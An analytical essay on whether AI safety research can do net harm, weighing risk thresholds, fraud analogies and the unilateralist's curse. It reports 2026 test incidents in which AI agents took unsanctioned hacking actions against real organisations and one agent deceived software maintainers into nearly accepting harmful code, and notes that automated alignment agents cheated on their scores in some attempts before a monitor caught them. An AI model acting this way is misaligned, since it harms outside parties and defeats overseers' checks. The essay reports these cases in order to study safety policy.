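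Days later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported its own incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most were part of one agent's long effort to deceive the maintainers of a public software project into accepting harmful code, which a human reviewer rejected. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

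AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, with the companies' safety filters switched off, to see the most the models could do. It had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Anthropic had never decided to accept the risk, because it didn't know the connection was open.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August, the evaluations were running again, internally and with outside partners, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Partners must now isolate their tests from the internet by default, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor each run live. Most of the paused training had also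 resumed, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that some high-risk training remained paused.

AISI ended every run within an hour of its security alert, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. In August, OpenAI still had many training and evaluation jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI said it would move safety and alignment work first, since the pause also delays research meant to prevent harm.

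None of these organisations decided to stop testing dangerous abilities. They still accept some risk to outsiders, but none has said how much. A member of ARC's team argued in 2023 that underestimating a model was much more dangerous than an accident during a test, and that careful evaluators could make the gap between the two risks extreme. This still seems right about the potential damage, but the argument assumed that evaluators would be careful, and Anthropic says its incidents would not have happened if its partner's tests had been sealed off as intended. Evaluators could have avoided most of this harm and still learned nearly everything they wanted to know.

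A tolerance threshold means little unless people say what it applies to. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which sounds negligible for a single run, but a company that does hundreds of thousands of runs at that rate should expect to break into someone's systems several times. AISI's rate of about one in 12 can't be compared with this one, because AISI left the internet open and counted runs of a single hard task.

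In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth incident from January, it concluded that its models had also tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had recklessly pursued the task even when it could cause harm. Its pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

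That simulation also shows that researchers can study the behaviour without attacking anyone, though they hadn't thought to build such a test before the accidents. METR, which will independently investigate Anthropic's incidents, reported in late August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

### AI systems that do alignment research

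Some researchers want AI to do much of the safety work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, argue that a shortage of human researchers holds alignment back, because the field has many more exciting ideas than people to pursue them. They built AI agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on one open problem, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, and set five agents to work on each. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in a loop:

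1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. A separate monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. An evaluator scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and checks that its general abilities have not clearly fallen.

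On each benchmark, a method is graded by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closes, (new score − old score)/(1 − old score). A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.85 has closed 75 percent of its gap. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90 percent of one gap and 10 percent of another gets √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30 percent, and a method that makes no progress on even one benchmark gets zero.

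Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on larger models. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each, at $150 an hour, to propose methods for seven of the failures. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20 percent on average. These figures overstate the agents' lead, since Anthropic also says that Claude's best method for deception did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents made about 150 attempts and kept the best, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

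Another experiment was closer to what AI companies may want to do. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

The methods themselves seem to have done little to advance AI capabilities. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten selected methods, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five cases. These passed the check because its samples were too small to rule out chance. The system that runs the agents, which Anthropic has published for anyone to use, could have a bigger side effect. A developer could replace its safety scores with capability scores and keep most of the rest. Companies with models good enough to run it could probably build their own version, so publication may not have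 sped them up much.

False assurance is a more serious worry. The study covers only failures that researchers can already measure, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the harder work will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Training pushes agents towards mistakes that human reviewers miss, and agents built from the same model may all make the same mistake. The agents in Anthropic's study cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by retraining the same model in the hope of a lucky score. A monitor caught them, but Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating.

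They also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. If so, automating research on both could widen the gap even if every safety project worked.

### Speeding up the abilities that alignment needs

Using existing models for safety research is less controversial than trying to make models better at it. Some researchers want to improve the abilities that alignment needs most, such as reasoning about philosophical questions where nobody can check the answer. The safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want to bring forward the point at which AI can do all safety work, relative to more dangerous milestones, and accept that this might speed up AI progress somewhat. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, suggests making models better at strategy so that they might recognise the danger and help people arrange a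 pause, but warns that this could backfire if the models are not aligned.

According to a critic of these proposals, current models reason badly about messy questions and are unreliable when there is no correct answer to check against. The critic argues that fixing these weaknesses would make models better at capabilities research as well as alignment research. Chain-of-thought prompting, for instance, looked harmless but helped lead to reasoning models. Training on logic puzzles has also improved results on unrelated mathematics tests.

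The critic also thinks skill at alignment research is the wrong bottleneck to work on. People can hand over alignment research only to a model they trust, and they still can't reliably stop models from flattering users or being dishonest. More capable models will probably acquire the skill anyway, so it would be better to work directly on making models trustworthy. Supporters sometimes reply that they are unlikely to speed up companies that already spend billions. But they also say the work is promising because companies neglect it, and the two claims are hard to reconcile if the same abilities drive capabilities research.

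A better reply is that the order of events matters more than the date. Suppose AI will be able to do safety research in 36 months and will become dangerous in 48. A project brings the first date forward by six months and the second by two. This leaves two months less overall, but the period in which AI can help grows from 12 months to 16. If a month of research with AI's help is worth m months without it, the total research done before AI becomes dangerous changes from 36 + 12m to 30 + 16m, which is an improvement if m is above 1.5. The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on how much the two kinds of ability overlap. If the project brings the dangerous date forward by five months, m has to be above 6. If it brings both dates forward equally, it can only do harm.

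The reply is strongest for narrow abilities and for research that people can check. It is weaker for general reasoning, where the overlap is probably large. And m could be negative if the AI's research is subtly wrong and people trust it. The calculation also leaves out work that AI can't speed up much, such as negotiating a treaty or building public support for a pause. That work loses two months either way. The critic doesn't claim to know that these projects would do net harm, but considers them an unnecessary risk when other safety work looks equally promising.

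### Which of these cases are net-negative

ARC's test of GPT-4 almost certainly did not do more harm than good. The harm depends on an unproven link between the test and a program that others would soon have built, and the team behind the test later became one of the few organisations able to investigate AI companies from outside.

FrontierMath is harder to judge because the relevant evidence is inside OpenAI. If OpenAI used the problems only to report scores, the benchmark probably did more good than harm. If it used them to choose between training methods, the balance depends on how much better the problems were than whatever it would have used instead. Either way, Epoch was wrong not to tell the mathematicians, because they couldn't apply their own thresholds for acceptable harm.

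The test runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations are the strongest candidates for net-negative research, because the damage is documented and sealed tests would have measured the same abilities without it. No one has published an estimate of the harm that the wider testing programme prevents, but a few break-ins would have to do very serious harm to outweigh the value of knowing what these models can do before millions of people use them.

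The most useful evidence about automated alignment research would come from testing whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not do. If the improvements disappear, companies could release more capable models because of safety scores that have become poor evidence of safety.

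## The case that the best amount is above zero

After AI agents attacked real targets during tests in 2026, the organisations that ran the tests tightened their rules but did not give up testing dangerous abilities. A general argument supports that choice. To be sure of never doing accidental harm, a research field would have to be so cautious that it lost more good than it prevented harm. The argument has four steps:

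1. Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which safety projects will do net harm.
2. Anyone who screens out every doubtful project will therefore screen out good ones too.
3. The good lost this way can be greater than the harm avoided.
4. When it is, the best policy lets through some projects that turn out to be harmful.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument about AI safety research in one place. Karnofsky makes the strongest case that people can't predict which projects will do harm. Christiano argues that a field that avoided every side effect would lose far more than it gained. The conclusion is familiar from business, and McKenzie applies it to online shops in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*.

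The argument applies only to projects that looked worthwhile at the start and turned out to be harmful. It doesn't justify projects that people expect to be net-negative, or avoidable harm, such as the damage from a hacking test that someone leaves connected to the internet by mistake.

### What shops do about fraud

McKenzie, who writes about finance and technology, discusses fraud with stolen card numbers, which costs the world roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year. In most cases the shop bears the loss. A shop could prevent nearly all of this fraud by meeting each new customer in person, but it would lose everyone who lives too far away. Even an extra box on the payment form drives away some honest customers. A sensible shop therefore stops adding checks when the next one would cost more in lost sales than it saves in fraud, and treats the remaining fraud as an ordinary business expense.

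How much fraud a shop should accept depends on its profit margin. Suppose an order is worth $100. A company that sells software at a 90 percent margin makes $90 if the customer is honest and loses $10 if the order is fraudulent, so it should take the order unless the chance of fraud is above 90 percent. A shop that sells phones at a 10 percent margin makes $10 or loses $90, so it should refuse any order with more than a 10 percent chance of fraud. These figures are illustrative, but McKenzie describes the same pattern. Sellers of video games and streaming subscriptions tolerate a lot of fraud, while sellers of phones and game consoles check suspicious orders much more carefully.

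Shops have advantages that AI safety researchers lack. They handle thousands of orders, soon find out which were fraudulent, and pay for most of their own mistakes. Safety researchers may never find out which projects did harm, and other people would suffer most of it. The comparison shows that refusing all risk can be wasteful, but it doesn't show whether AI safety research is more like selling software or selling phones.

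### Calculating the threshold

Suppose a project brings a benefit B if it goes well and a harm H if it goes badly, and p is the probability of harm. Its expected value is (1 − p)B − pH, which is positive when p is below B/(B + H). For someone who cares only about expected value, that fraction is the tolerance threshold. It is 50 percent if the harm is as large as the benefit, and 25 percent if the harm is three times as large.

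Suppose a field has 100 possible projects, all with the same B and H. Forty have a 5 percent chance of doing harm, forty have a 30 percent chance, and twenty have a 60 percent chance.

| Size of the harm | Threshold | Projects accepted | Harmful projects expected | Expected value | Expected value of doing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = B | 50% | 80 | 14 | 52B | 48B |
| H = 3B | 25% | 40 | 2 | 32B | −4B |
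| H = 20B | 4.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −446B |

When the harm is as large as the benefit, the field should accept the projects with a 5 or 30 percent risk, and expect 2 harmful projects in the first group and 12 in the second. Accepting only the safest 40 projects would avoid those 12, but it would also lose 28 good ones and reduce the expected value from 52B to 36B. The field should still reject the 20 projects with a 60 percent risk, although about 8 of them would have done good.

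If the harm is 20 times the benefit, even a 5 percent risk is slightly too high, and the best number of harmful projects is zero. So the argument doesn't prove that every field should accept some harm. Two people who agree on the risk of every project can still disagree about whether to accept eighty of them or none if they disagree about how large the harm is relative to the benefit.

Many projects have no important effect either way, so the threshold applies to the probability of harm if a project does have an important effect. A project with a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing, a 6 percent chance of helping and a 4 percent chance of doing harm should therefore count as a 40 percent risk. But it is much more likely to waste effort than to do damage, so some researchers think people in the field should worry more about useless work than about harmful work.

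The risks in the table are also fixed, but researchers can sometimes learn more before they start. If H = B, a perfect review of the forty projects with a 30 percent risk would catch the 12 harmful ones and keep the 28 good ones, which would be worth up to 0.3B per project. Real reviews are much less reliable, but they can also take little effort. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours collection recommends discussing an alignment project with other people first if it might also remove an obstacle to AGI. The expert expects most of these discussions to end with a decision to go ahead.

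### Barely better than even odds

In a July 2025 interview, published by 80,000 Hours as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky estimated that safety work has worse than 51-to-49 odds of doing good and gave several examples of how it could backfire. An alignment method might excite people so much that they drop another approach that would have worked. Someone who does excellent safety work might annoy a person whose cooperation matters. Much of the work also influences policy, and most policies either concentrate control over AI, which makes it easier for a few people to seize power, or spread it out, which makes safety rules harder to enforce.

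Odds of 51 to 49 support the claim that nobody can pick out the harmful projects in advance, but they weaken the claim that caution loses more than it saves. If good and harmful projects look almost the same beforehand, caution removes them in almost equal numbers. A project with a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing harm is worth doing only if the harm would be less than about 1.04 times the benefit (0.51/0.49). If the harm and the benefit would be equal, the project's expected value is only 2% of the benefit.

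Karnofsky still recommends the work, because the arrival of advanced AI may be the most important event in human history and even a slight advantage could be very valuable. That reasoning makes sense if the possible harm is no larger than the possible benefit, but if the harm is even 5 percent larger, higher stakes increase the expected loss.

Karnofsky's odds are about the effect on everyone who will ever live, over billions of years. By that measure, he says, giving out bed nets against malaria would also be very close to 50-50. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that work on interpretability, alignment and security was closer to 60-40 when judged by its effects over 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky said he would probably agree that those odds are more reasonable for this smaller goal, but he doubted that it motivates most people who go into AI.

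At 60-40, a project can be worth doing even if the harm would be almost one and a half times the benefit. The 60-40 figure seems more relevant to the disputes over RLHF and interpretability, which are mainly about lost time in the next few decades. But both figures are impressions that two people gave in conversation, and nobody has checked them against the results of past projects.

### What caution costs

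Christiano estimates that the whole safety field affects the speed of AI progress by less than 1 percent, and he thinks a policy of avoiding side effects would be a bad mistake. He says researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety, and in return companies would adopt AI only slightly later. His main examples are RLHF and robustness.

Research on robustness often leaves general capabilities unchanged, but Christiano points out that unreliability keeps many businesses from using AI, and that a company like Google hesitates to release a model that confidently says false things. Research that fixes these problems in real systems therefore makes those systems more valuable. If he is right, researchers who want no commercial side effects have to avoid working on many of the problems in current systems.

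He supports some kinds of caution, and is more sympathetic to the view that safety researchers should not build larger models just to study those models' problems sooner. They can prepare now and do that work once such models exist, when most of the easy discoveries will still be available. A permanent ban on work with side effects would prevent researchers from ever making those discoveries.

He would also rather criticise publicity than research. According to him, Anthropic trained a chatbot very similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT came out and used it for research without publicising it, even though the company believed public demonstrations would help it raise money. A company that does this can learn from a method without setting off a rush of investment, at least until someone else releases a similar product.

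Two of the experts who answered 80,000 Hours also think people are too cautious. Expert 2 defends work on amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them do or judge tasks too hard for them alone. The expert says people are often told to work only on purer safety research, but thinks a complete solution will also need the mixed kinds. If it does, that is a good reason to accept some side effects.

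Expert 10 argues that one engineer or researcher usually speeds up capabilities very little, and that the benefits can easily be larger because the person gains skills and contacts and can help an organisation do better safety research. But the expert also says employees should watch what their company does, speak up when they object, and avoid depending so much on their salary or position that they couldn't leave. Someone who ignores this advice may lose many of the benefits and still contribute to capabilities.

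*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a forum post from October 2023, argues that fear of speeding up AI was paralysing the alignment community. Researchers who avoid risky topics and stop talking freely to each other do worse research, and the people building the most advanced systems never see their results. The post also warns that if everyone who worries about AI leaves the field, the remaining experts will tell governments considering a pause that it is unnecessary.

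Much of the evidence in the post is advice from prominent people to be cautious, which doesn't show how much research the field lost. The best evidence is a quotation from a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Staff there feared that discussing their work with other alignment researchers would spread their way of thinking to OpenAI and speed up capabilities. The former researcher thought they had too little evidence for this fear and "should have shared more". This is a first-hand account of excessive caution, but it is one person's judgment, and colleagues who kept the policy presumably disagreed.

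In a later debate about publishing, another participant compared two extremes. He estimated that more than ten times as many people were trying to improve capabilities as safety, so if all the safety researchers switched to capabilities and were equally good at it, capabilities would advance less than 10 percent faster. If they stopped publishing instead, and this made their work half as productive, safety research would slow by 50 percent.

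The second figure is an assumption, and the comparison is weaker than it looks. At Christiano's rate, where each month of lost time offsets ten months of safety research, a 10 percent increase in the speed of capabilities progress would cancel all of the field's progress on safety. So the argument also assumes that safety researchers advance capabilities much less by accident than they would on purpose. That is plausible for most projects, but critics of RLHF would say that the field's best-known method is an exception.

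Some caution also has little downside. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains why he won't discuss some of his ideas about how AGI will work, even with other safety researchers. He thinks these ideas are either wrong or likely to bring AGI closer. If a safety project depends on one of them, he would rather people worked on something else until a capabilities researcher publishes it, which he expects to happen sooner or later. Waiting does little harm as long as there is other useful work to do in the meantime.

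A commenter under *I Would Have Solved Alignment* makes the same argument and decides case by case what to publish. The commenter finds this stressful and never knows whether the decisions are right, but thinks it is far better than a blanket rule. The post's author replied that most people would do more good if they stopped considering timelines altogether. The argument for accepting some harm doesn't support that advice, because anyone who ignores the possible harm is setting H at zero and would accept all 100 projects in the example, including the twenty that are more likely to do harm than good.

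### When projects share a mistake

The example gives the expected number of harmful projects, but the actual number could be very different. If the forty projects with a 30 percent risk are independent, about 12 will do harm, and the number will rarely be above 18. But they might all depend on one assumption, such as that the faults researchers find in today's models resemble those of more dangerous ones. In that case, there would be a 30 percent chance that all forty do harm and a 70 percent chance that none do.

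If H = B, the expected value is 16B in both cases, so someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer independent projects. Someone who wants to avoid a disaster should prefer them, because a shared mistake means a 30 percent chance of losing 40B. The harm from forty failures can also be more than forty times the harm from one. When one safety test misses a fault, another may catch it, but if every test has the same blind spot, a company may confidently release a dangerous model.

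Wiblin asked Karnofsky about doubling every kind of safety work at once. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better than 51 to 49, because the overall result depends less on chance when there are more projects. He also thinks some projects push in opposite directions, so their mistakes partly cancel. If about a hundred independent projects of equal size each have a 51 percent chance of doing good, the chance that they do more good than harm overall is about 58 percent. With ten thousand projects, it is about 98 percent.

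This reassurance disappears if projects tend even slightly to share mistakes. If the correlation between the results of any two projects is only 0.1, the chance that the field does more good than harm never rises much above roughly 52 percent, however many projects it runs. A field that accepts some risk should therefore also limit how many of its projects depend on the same assumption, even if each looks good on its own.

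### Harm that nobody can undo

Harmful research can be harder to recover from than the theft of a phone from a shop. Researchers can't take back an idea that others are already using, and nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Critics may say that expected values are the wrong way to make decisions when the possible harm is so extreme.

One reply is that the threshold already allows for this, because a larger H lowers it. But a single project usually does harm by slightly raising the probability of catastrophe, and does good by slightly lowering it. Suppose a project will either lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points or raise it by the same amount. H then equals B however terrible extinction would be, so the threshold is 50 percent. A catastrophe that happens because nobody did the necessary safety research would also be as permanent as one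 caused by harmful research.

This reply leaves out the option of waiting. The formula compares starting a project now with never doing it, but researchers can often start later, when they know more. If H = B, starting now on a project with a 30 percent risk of harm is worth 0.4B. Suppose that in a year researchers will know whether the project would do harm, and that the delay reduces the benefit by a fifth. They can then drop the project if it would do harm, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.8B = 0.56B. Waiting is better here unless the delay reduces the benefit by more than about 43 percent.

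The risk of irreversible harm gives researchers a reason to wait when they expect to learn something important soon. If they would know no more in a year than they do now, waiting wastes time. For serial work, a late start may also mean that nobody finishes before the results are needed.

### Who makes the estimates

The people who estimate these risks often have something to gain. Researchers want to continue their projects, and companies want to release products. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, and his wife is its president and a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in its success. That could bias him towards thinking safety work at AI companies is worthwhile, although it doesn't easily explain why he gives his own work such poor odds. Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours collection has seen people at companies that advance capabilities come to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and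 suspects that wishful thinking and social pressure are a large part of the reason. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* warns that overconfidence in the field may also bias people towards action.

Biased estimates do the most damage when the harm (H) would be large compared with the benefit (B). Suppose researchers always report half the true risk. If H = B, the field accepts all 100 projects instead of 80, and the expected value falls only from 52B to 48B. If H = 3B, projects with a true risk of 30 percent appear to have a 15 percent risk and pass the 25 percent threshold. The field then accepts 80 projects instead of 40. On average, 14 turn out to be harmful instead of 2, and the expected value falls from 32B to 24B.

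One remedy for understated risk is a stricter threshold. If everyone reports half the true risk, a limit of 12.5 percent on reported risk gives the same decisions as a limit of 25 percent on true risk. But researchers don't all understate risk equally, and the stricter limit would stop someone who correctly reports a risk of 15 percent. It also helps to ask several people with no stake in the project to estimate its risk, especially if many groups could start it. Otherwise the most optimistic group decides for everyone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

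Cautious people can be biased too. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that fear distorts their estimates, because people feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. They may doubt an uncertain benefit, such as making AI risk more credible to other researchers, while accepting an equally uncertain story about how one paper could speed up AI. This shows that a sceptical reviewer isn't necessarily accurate, but it doesn't show that the two biases are equally strong, since researchers and companies also have careers and money at stake.

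Even an unbiased researcher might choose a threshold that other people would reject. McKenzie notes that in cases such as identity theft, companies can "spend other people's risk budgets" for their own benefit, and he sees considerable room for regulation there. AI research has the same problem whenever outsiders bear most of the possible harm. A company that counts only its own losses will use too small a value for H, so its threshold will be too high even if it knows the probability of harm exactly.

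## The case for refusing work that might be net-negative

Some people reject this way of deciding altogether. They think researchers have no right to choose a threshold when everyone else would bear the harm, or they expect a field with so much money behind it to misjudge the harms and benefits. These critics follow different rules, some of which allow most of the disputed research.

### Four strict positions

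None of the critics discussed here holds the strictest possible rule, which is never to do work with any harmful side effect. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, quoted in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, come closest by suggesting that researchers choose topics with no application to capabilities. But they offer this as the simplest of several options, and they also explain how to do riskier interpretability research carefully.

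A looser rule allows side effects but forbids work with a real chance of doing more harm than good. Expert 5 in the 80,000 Hours collection comes close to this view. The expert thinks nobody has a plan for keeping AGI from destroying the world, and compares AI companies to firms that pull in an asteroid in the hope of making a profit. In the expert's view, people should make sure their work doesn't contribute to that outcome, or not work, but a job in AI is acceptable at a company that doesn't push the limits of capabilities, keeps all its research closed and doesn't attract newcomers to the field.

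Conjecture would accept deliberate work on capabilities only with overwhelming evidence that it is necessary. Its post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* compares such work to stealing, which most people think is occasionally justified but requires much stronger evidence than an ordinary decision. Conjecture said in the comments that it also worries about the side effects of safety work and has an internal policy on hazardous information. But it mainly criticizes people who advance capabilities on purpose and say this helps alignment.

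In *Request* (2023), Soares asks people to stop only if they push the frontier of AI capabilities "directly and purposefully for its own sake". He exempts alignment researchers whose work sometimes pushes that frontier as a side effect, though he would make some of their trade-offs differently. He doesn't want a permanent halt, because he thinks humanity must build AGI eventually, once it understands what it is doing.

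The four rules give different answers about the same projects:

| Rule | Safety project with a small side effect and almost no chance of net harm | Safety project with a 20% chance of net harm and a positive expected value | Building a stronger model in order to study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful side effects | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| No real chance of net harm | Go ahead | Refuse | Refuse |
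| Overwhelming evidence first | Go ahead | Refuse unless the case is overwhelming | Refuse unless the case is overwhelming |
| No deliberate capabilities work | Go ahead | Go ahead | Refuse |

Expert 3 combines two of these rules in advising researchers to avoid advancing capabilities, or at least to keep any advance secret. The one clear exception is an advance that follows necessarily from the most serial alignment work and stays private.

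Soares's request doesn't set a limit on how much risk of harm is acceptable, because it depends on what researchers are trying to do rather than on the odds of harm. Critics therefore can't use it to argue against RLHF or interpretability, though they can use Expert 5's position, at least if the researchers publish.

In a comment under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Rohin Shah objected to rules that count only harms. Another commenter had written that it was prudent to leave an overhang open unless one was nearly certain that others would soon close it anyway and that closing it early would not speed up later progress. Shah answered that he found it "extremely weird" to avoid anything with negative effects, however many positive effects it has. The commenter hadn't meant to go that far, and claimed only that closing an overhang usually does more harm than good and needs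 a stronger justification. In the formula B/(B + H), a rule that counts only harms sets the benefit B to zero, so the threshold is zero for every project.

### How much proof to demand

Conjecture has two reasons for demanding overwhelming evidence. The first is that investment, publications, prestige and excitement about new models reward capabilities work much more than alignment work, so people look harder for arguments that capabilities work is necessary, and find them sooner. The second is that a single group can advance capabilities without asking anyone else.

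A convincing argument for a project is weaker evidence when many people had a reason to look for one. Suppose half of all proposed projects would help and half would do net harm, and researchers can make a convincing case for 90 percent of the helpful ones. If few people try to defend harmful projects, perhaps only 10 percent of those will have a convincing case, and a project with a convincing case has a 90 percent chance of being helpful (0.9/(0.9 + 0.1)). If money and prestige raise that 10 percent to 60 percent, the chance falls to 60 percent (0.9/(0.9 + 0.6)).

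Now suppose that an overwhelming case exists for only 20 percent of the good projects and 1 percent of the bad ones. If a field demands such a case, about 95 percent of the projects it accepts will be good, but it will turn down four-fifths of the good projects. Out of 100 proposals, half of them good, it will accept 10 good ones and, on average, half a bad one, compared with 45 good and 30 bad if it accepts every convincing case. Let B be the benefit of one good project. If a bad project does an equal amount of harm, the lower standard produces more net benefit (15B against 9.5B). If the harm is three times the benefit, the higher standard is much better (8.5B against −45B). The figures are invented, but they show that biased arguments alone don't justify demanding overwhelming evidence. The harm also has to exceed the benefit, in this example by about a fifth.

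Shah doubted that the bias exists among alignment researchers. He had worked at DeepMind and at CHAI, a research centre for AI safety, and the incentives Conjecture listed did not match his experience. Social pressure to work on safety and a wish to do something important affected him more. He also thought people had put far more effort into persuading alignment researchers to be cautious than into persuading them to advance capabilities.

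Conjecture replied that alignment researchers belong to the wider world too, and that many work at AI companies or socialize with people who do. Shah pointed out that these researchers believe AI has more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, even though most of the world has told them this is silly, so their own community seems to influence them more than the wider world does. He would have accepted the narrower claim that researchers surrounded by people who admire capabilities work should worry about being biased towards it.

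That narrower claim seems right, so how much proof we demand should depend on who is making the argument. A researcher at a company that sells AI models has a stronger motive to believe the work is safe than an academic whose friends would disapprove of it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes taking a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, or to lose money on his Anthropic shares, but recognised that the shares might still distort his incentives. One reader asked why he would take shares at all, when his job might require him to conclude that a model was unsafe to release. Refusing the shares would remove that conflict of interest and still let him do the work.

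### Permanent loss and small accelerations

Expert 3 expects humanity to destroy itself if it gets AGI well before learning how to aim it, because the most mistakenly optimistic group will use it first. They think this danger outweighs benefits such as learning about the latest models or influencing the people who build them. Conjecture says each advance in capabilities without a solution to alignment is like rolling a die, with worse odds each time.

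Suppose there are ten successive advances, the first with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the second with 2 percent, and so on up to 10 percent. The chance of surviving all ten is about 57 percent. Safety research that reduced each of those risks by a fifth would raise it to 64 percent. But if the same research also caused one extra advance with an 11 percent risk, the whole gain would disappear. This is a good argument against research that causes extra advances, but a weaker one against research that only makes the same advances happen a little sooner. In that case, the harm depends on how much safer the later advances would have been with more time.

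Treating extinction as infinitely bad doesn't help the strict side, because refusing to do safety research also leaves some chance of extinction. Expert 5's belief that nobody has a workable plan supports refusal better. If safety research is almost certain to fail, the main benefit left to hope for is delay, and even a month's delay gives eight billion people another month of life. One commenter under *Request* rejected this goal, arguing that risking alignment for future people to gain a few months would be "deeply selfish". The lack of a plan is also a reason to look for one, so the argument for refusal works only if more research is unlikely to find one in time.

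Conjecture's warning that small accelerations add up is correct as far as it goes. Expert 8 estimates that one person who works on capabilities for ten years brings AGI about 15 hours closer. If the effects add up, a thousand people would bring it about 20 months closer. If safety researchers have a tenth of that effect, as Christiano guesses, a thousand of them would still bring it two months closer. That total isn't negligible just because each person's share is small.

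But the same thousand people would also do ten thousand years of safety research. Multiplying both the harm and the benefit by a thousand doesn't change which is larger. The larger scale strengthens the argument for refusal only if the combined acceleration does damage that each person's contribution alone would not, for example by starting a race between companies or by leaving too little time for research that has to be done in sequence.

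### The unilateralist's curse

A field with no financial incentives and no bias could still do too much harmful work if each group decides for itself what work to do. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this problem.

Suppose ten research groups each discover a result that would do net harm if anyone published it. Each group has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 percent. With twenty groups, that chance rises to about 88 percent. In general, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is each group's chance of error and N is the number of groups.

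The problem arises even though every group wants what is best for everyone and is usually right. The most optimistic group decides the outcome, and the more groups there are, the more the highest estimate tends to exceed the true value. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example from atomic physics. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether his decision to confide was wrong,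 but it shows how one person, acting on an estimate of a rival's progress, can decide a matter that affects everyone.

Groups can reduce the problem in several ways:

- They can share their evidence before anyone acts. This may be impossible if sharing the evidence is itself the danger, or if the groups don't know about each other.
- Each can demand a higher estimated value before acting. In one of the paper's models, a lone agent should act if its estimate is above 0, each of two agents should wait for 0.54, and each of four for 1, where 1 is the standard deviation of their errors.
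- They can vote. In the example, a majority would publish only if at least six of the ten groups were wrong, which has a chance of about 1 in 7,000.

The vote works this well only because the mistakes are independent. AI safety researchers read many of the same papers and forum posts. If all ten groups relied on one flawed argument, there would be a 10 percent chance that all of them judged the result safe, whether they voted or not. Shared mistakes therefore reduce both the curse and the benefit of voting.

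There is a precedent for acting together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

The curse also works in reverse when any one reviewer can veto a project. If each of ten reviewers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, together they will block about 65 percent of good projects. Requiring everyone's approval would bias a field against useful work as much as a lack of coordination biases it towards harmful work.

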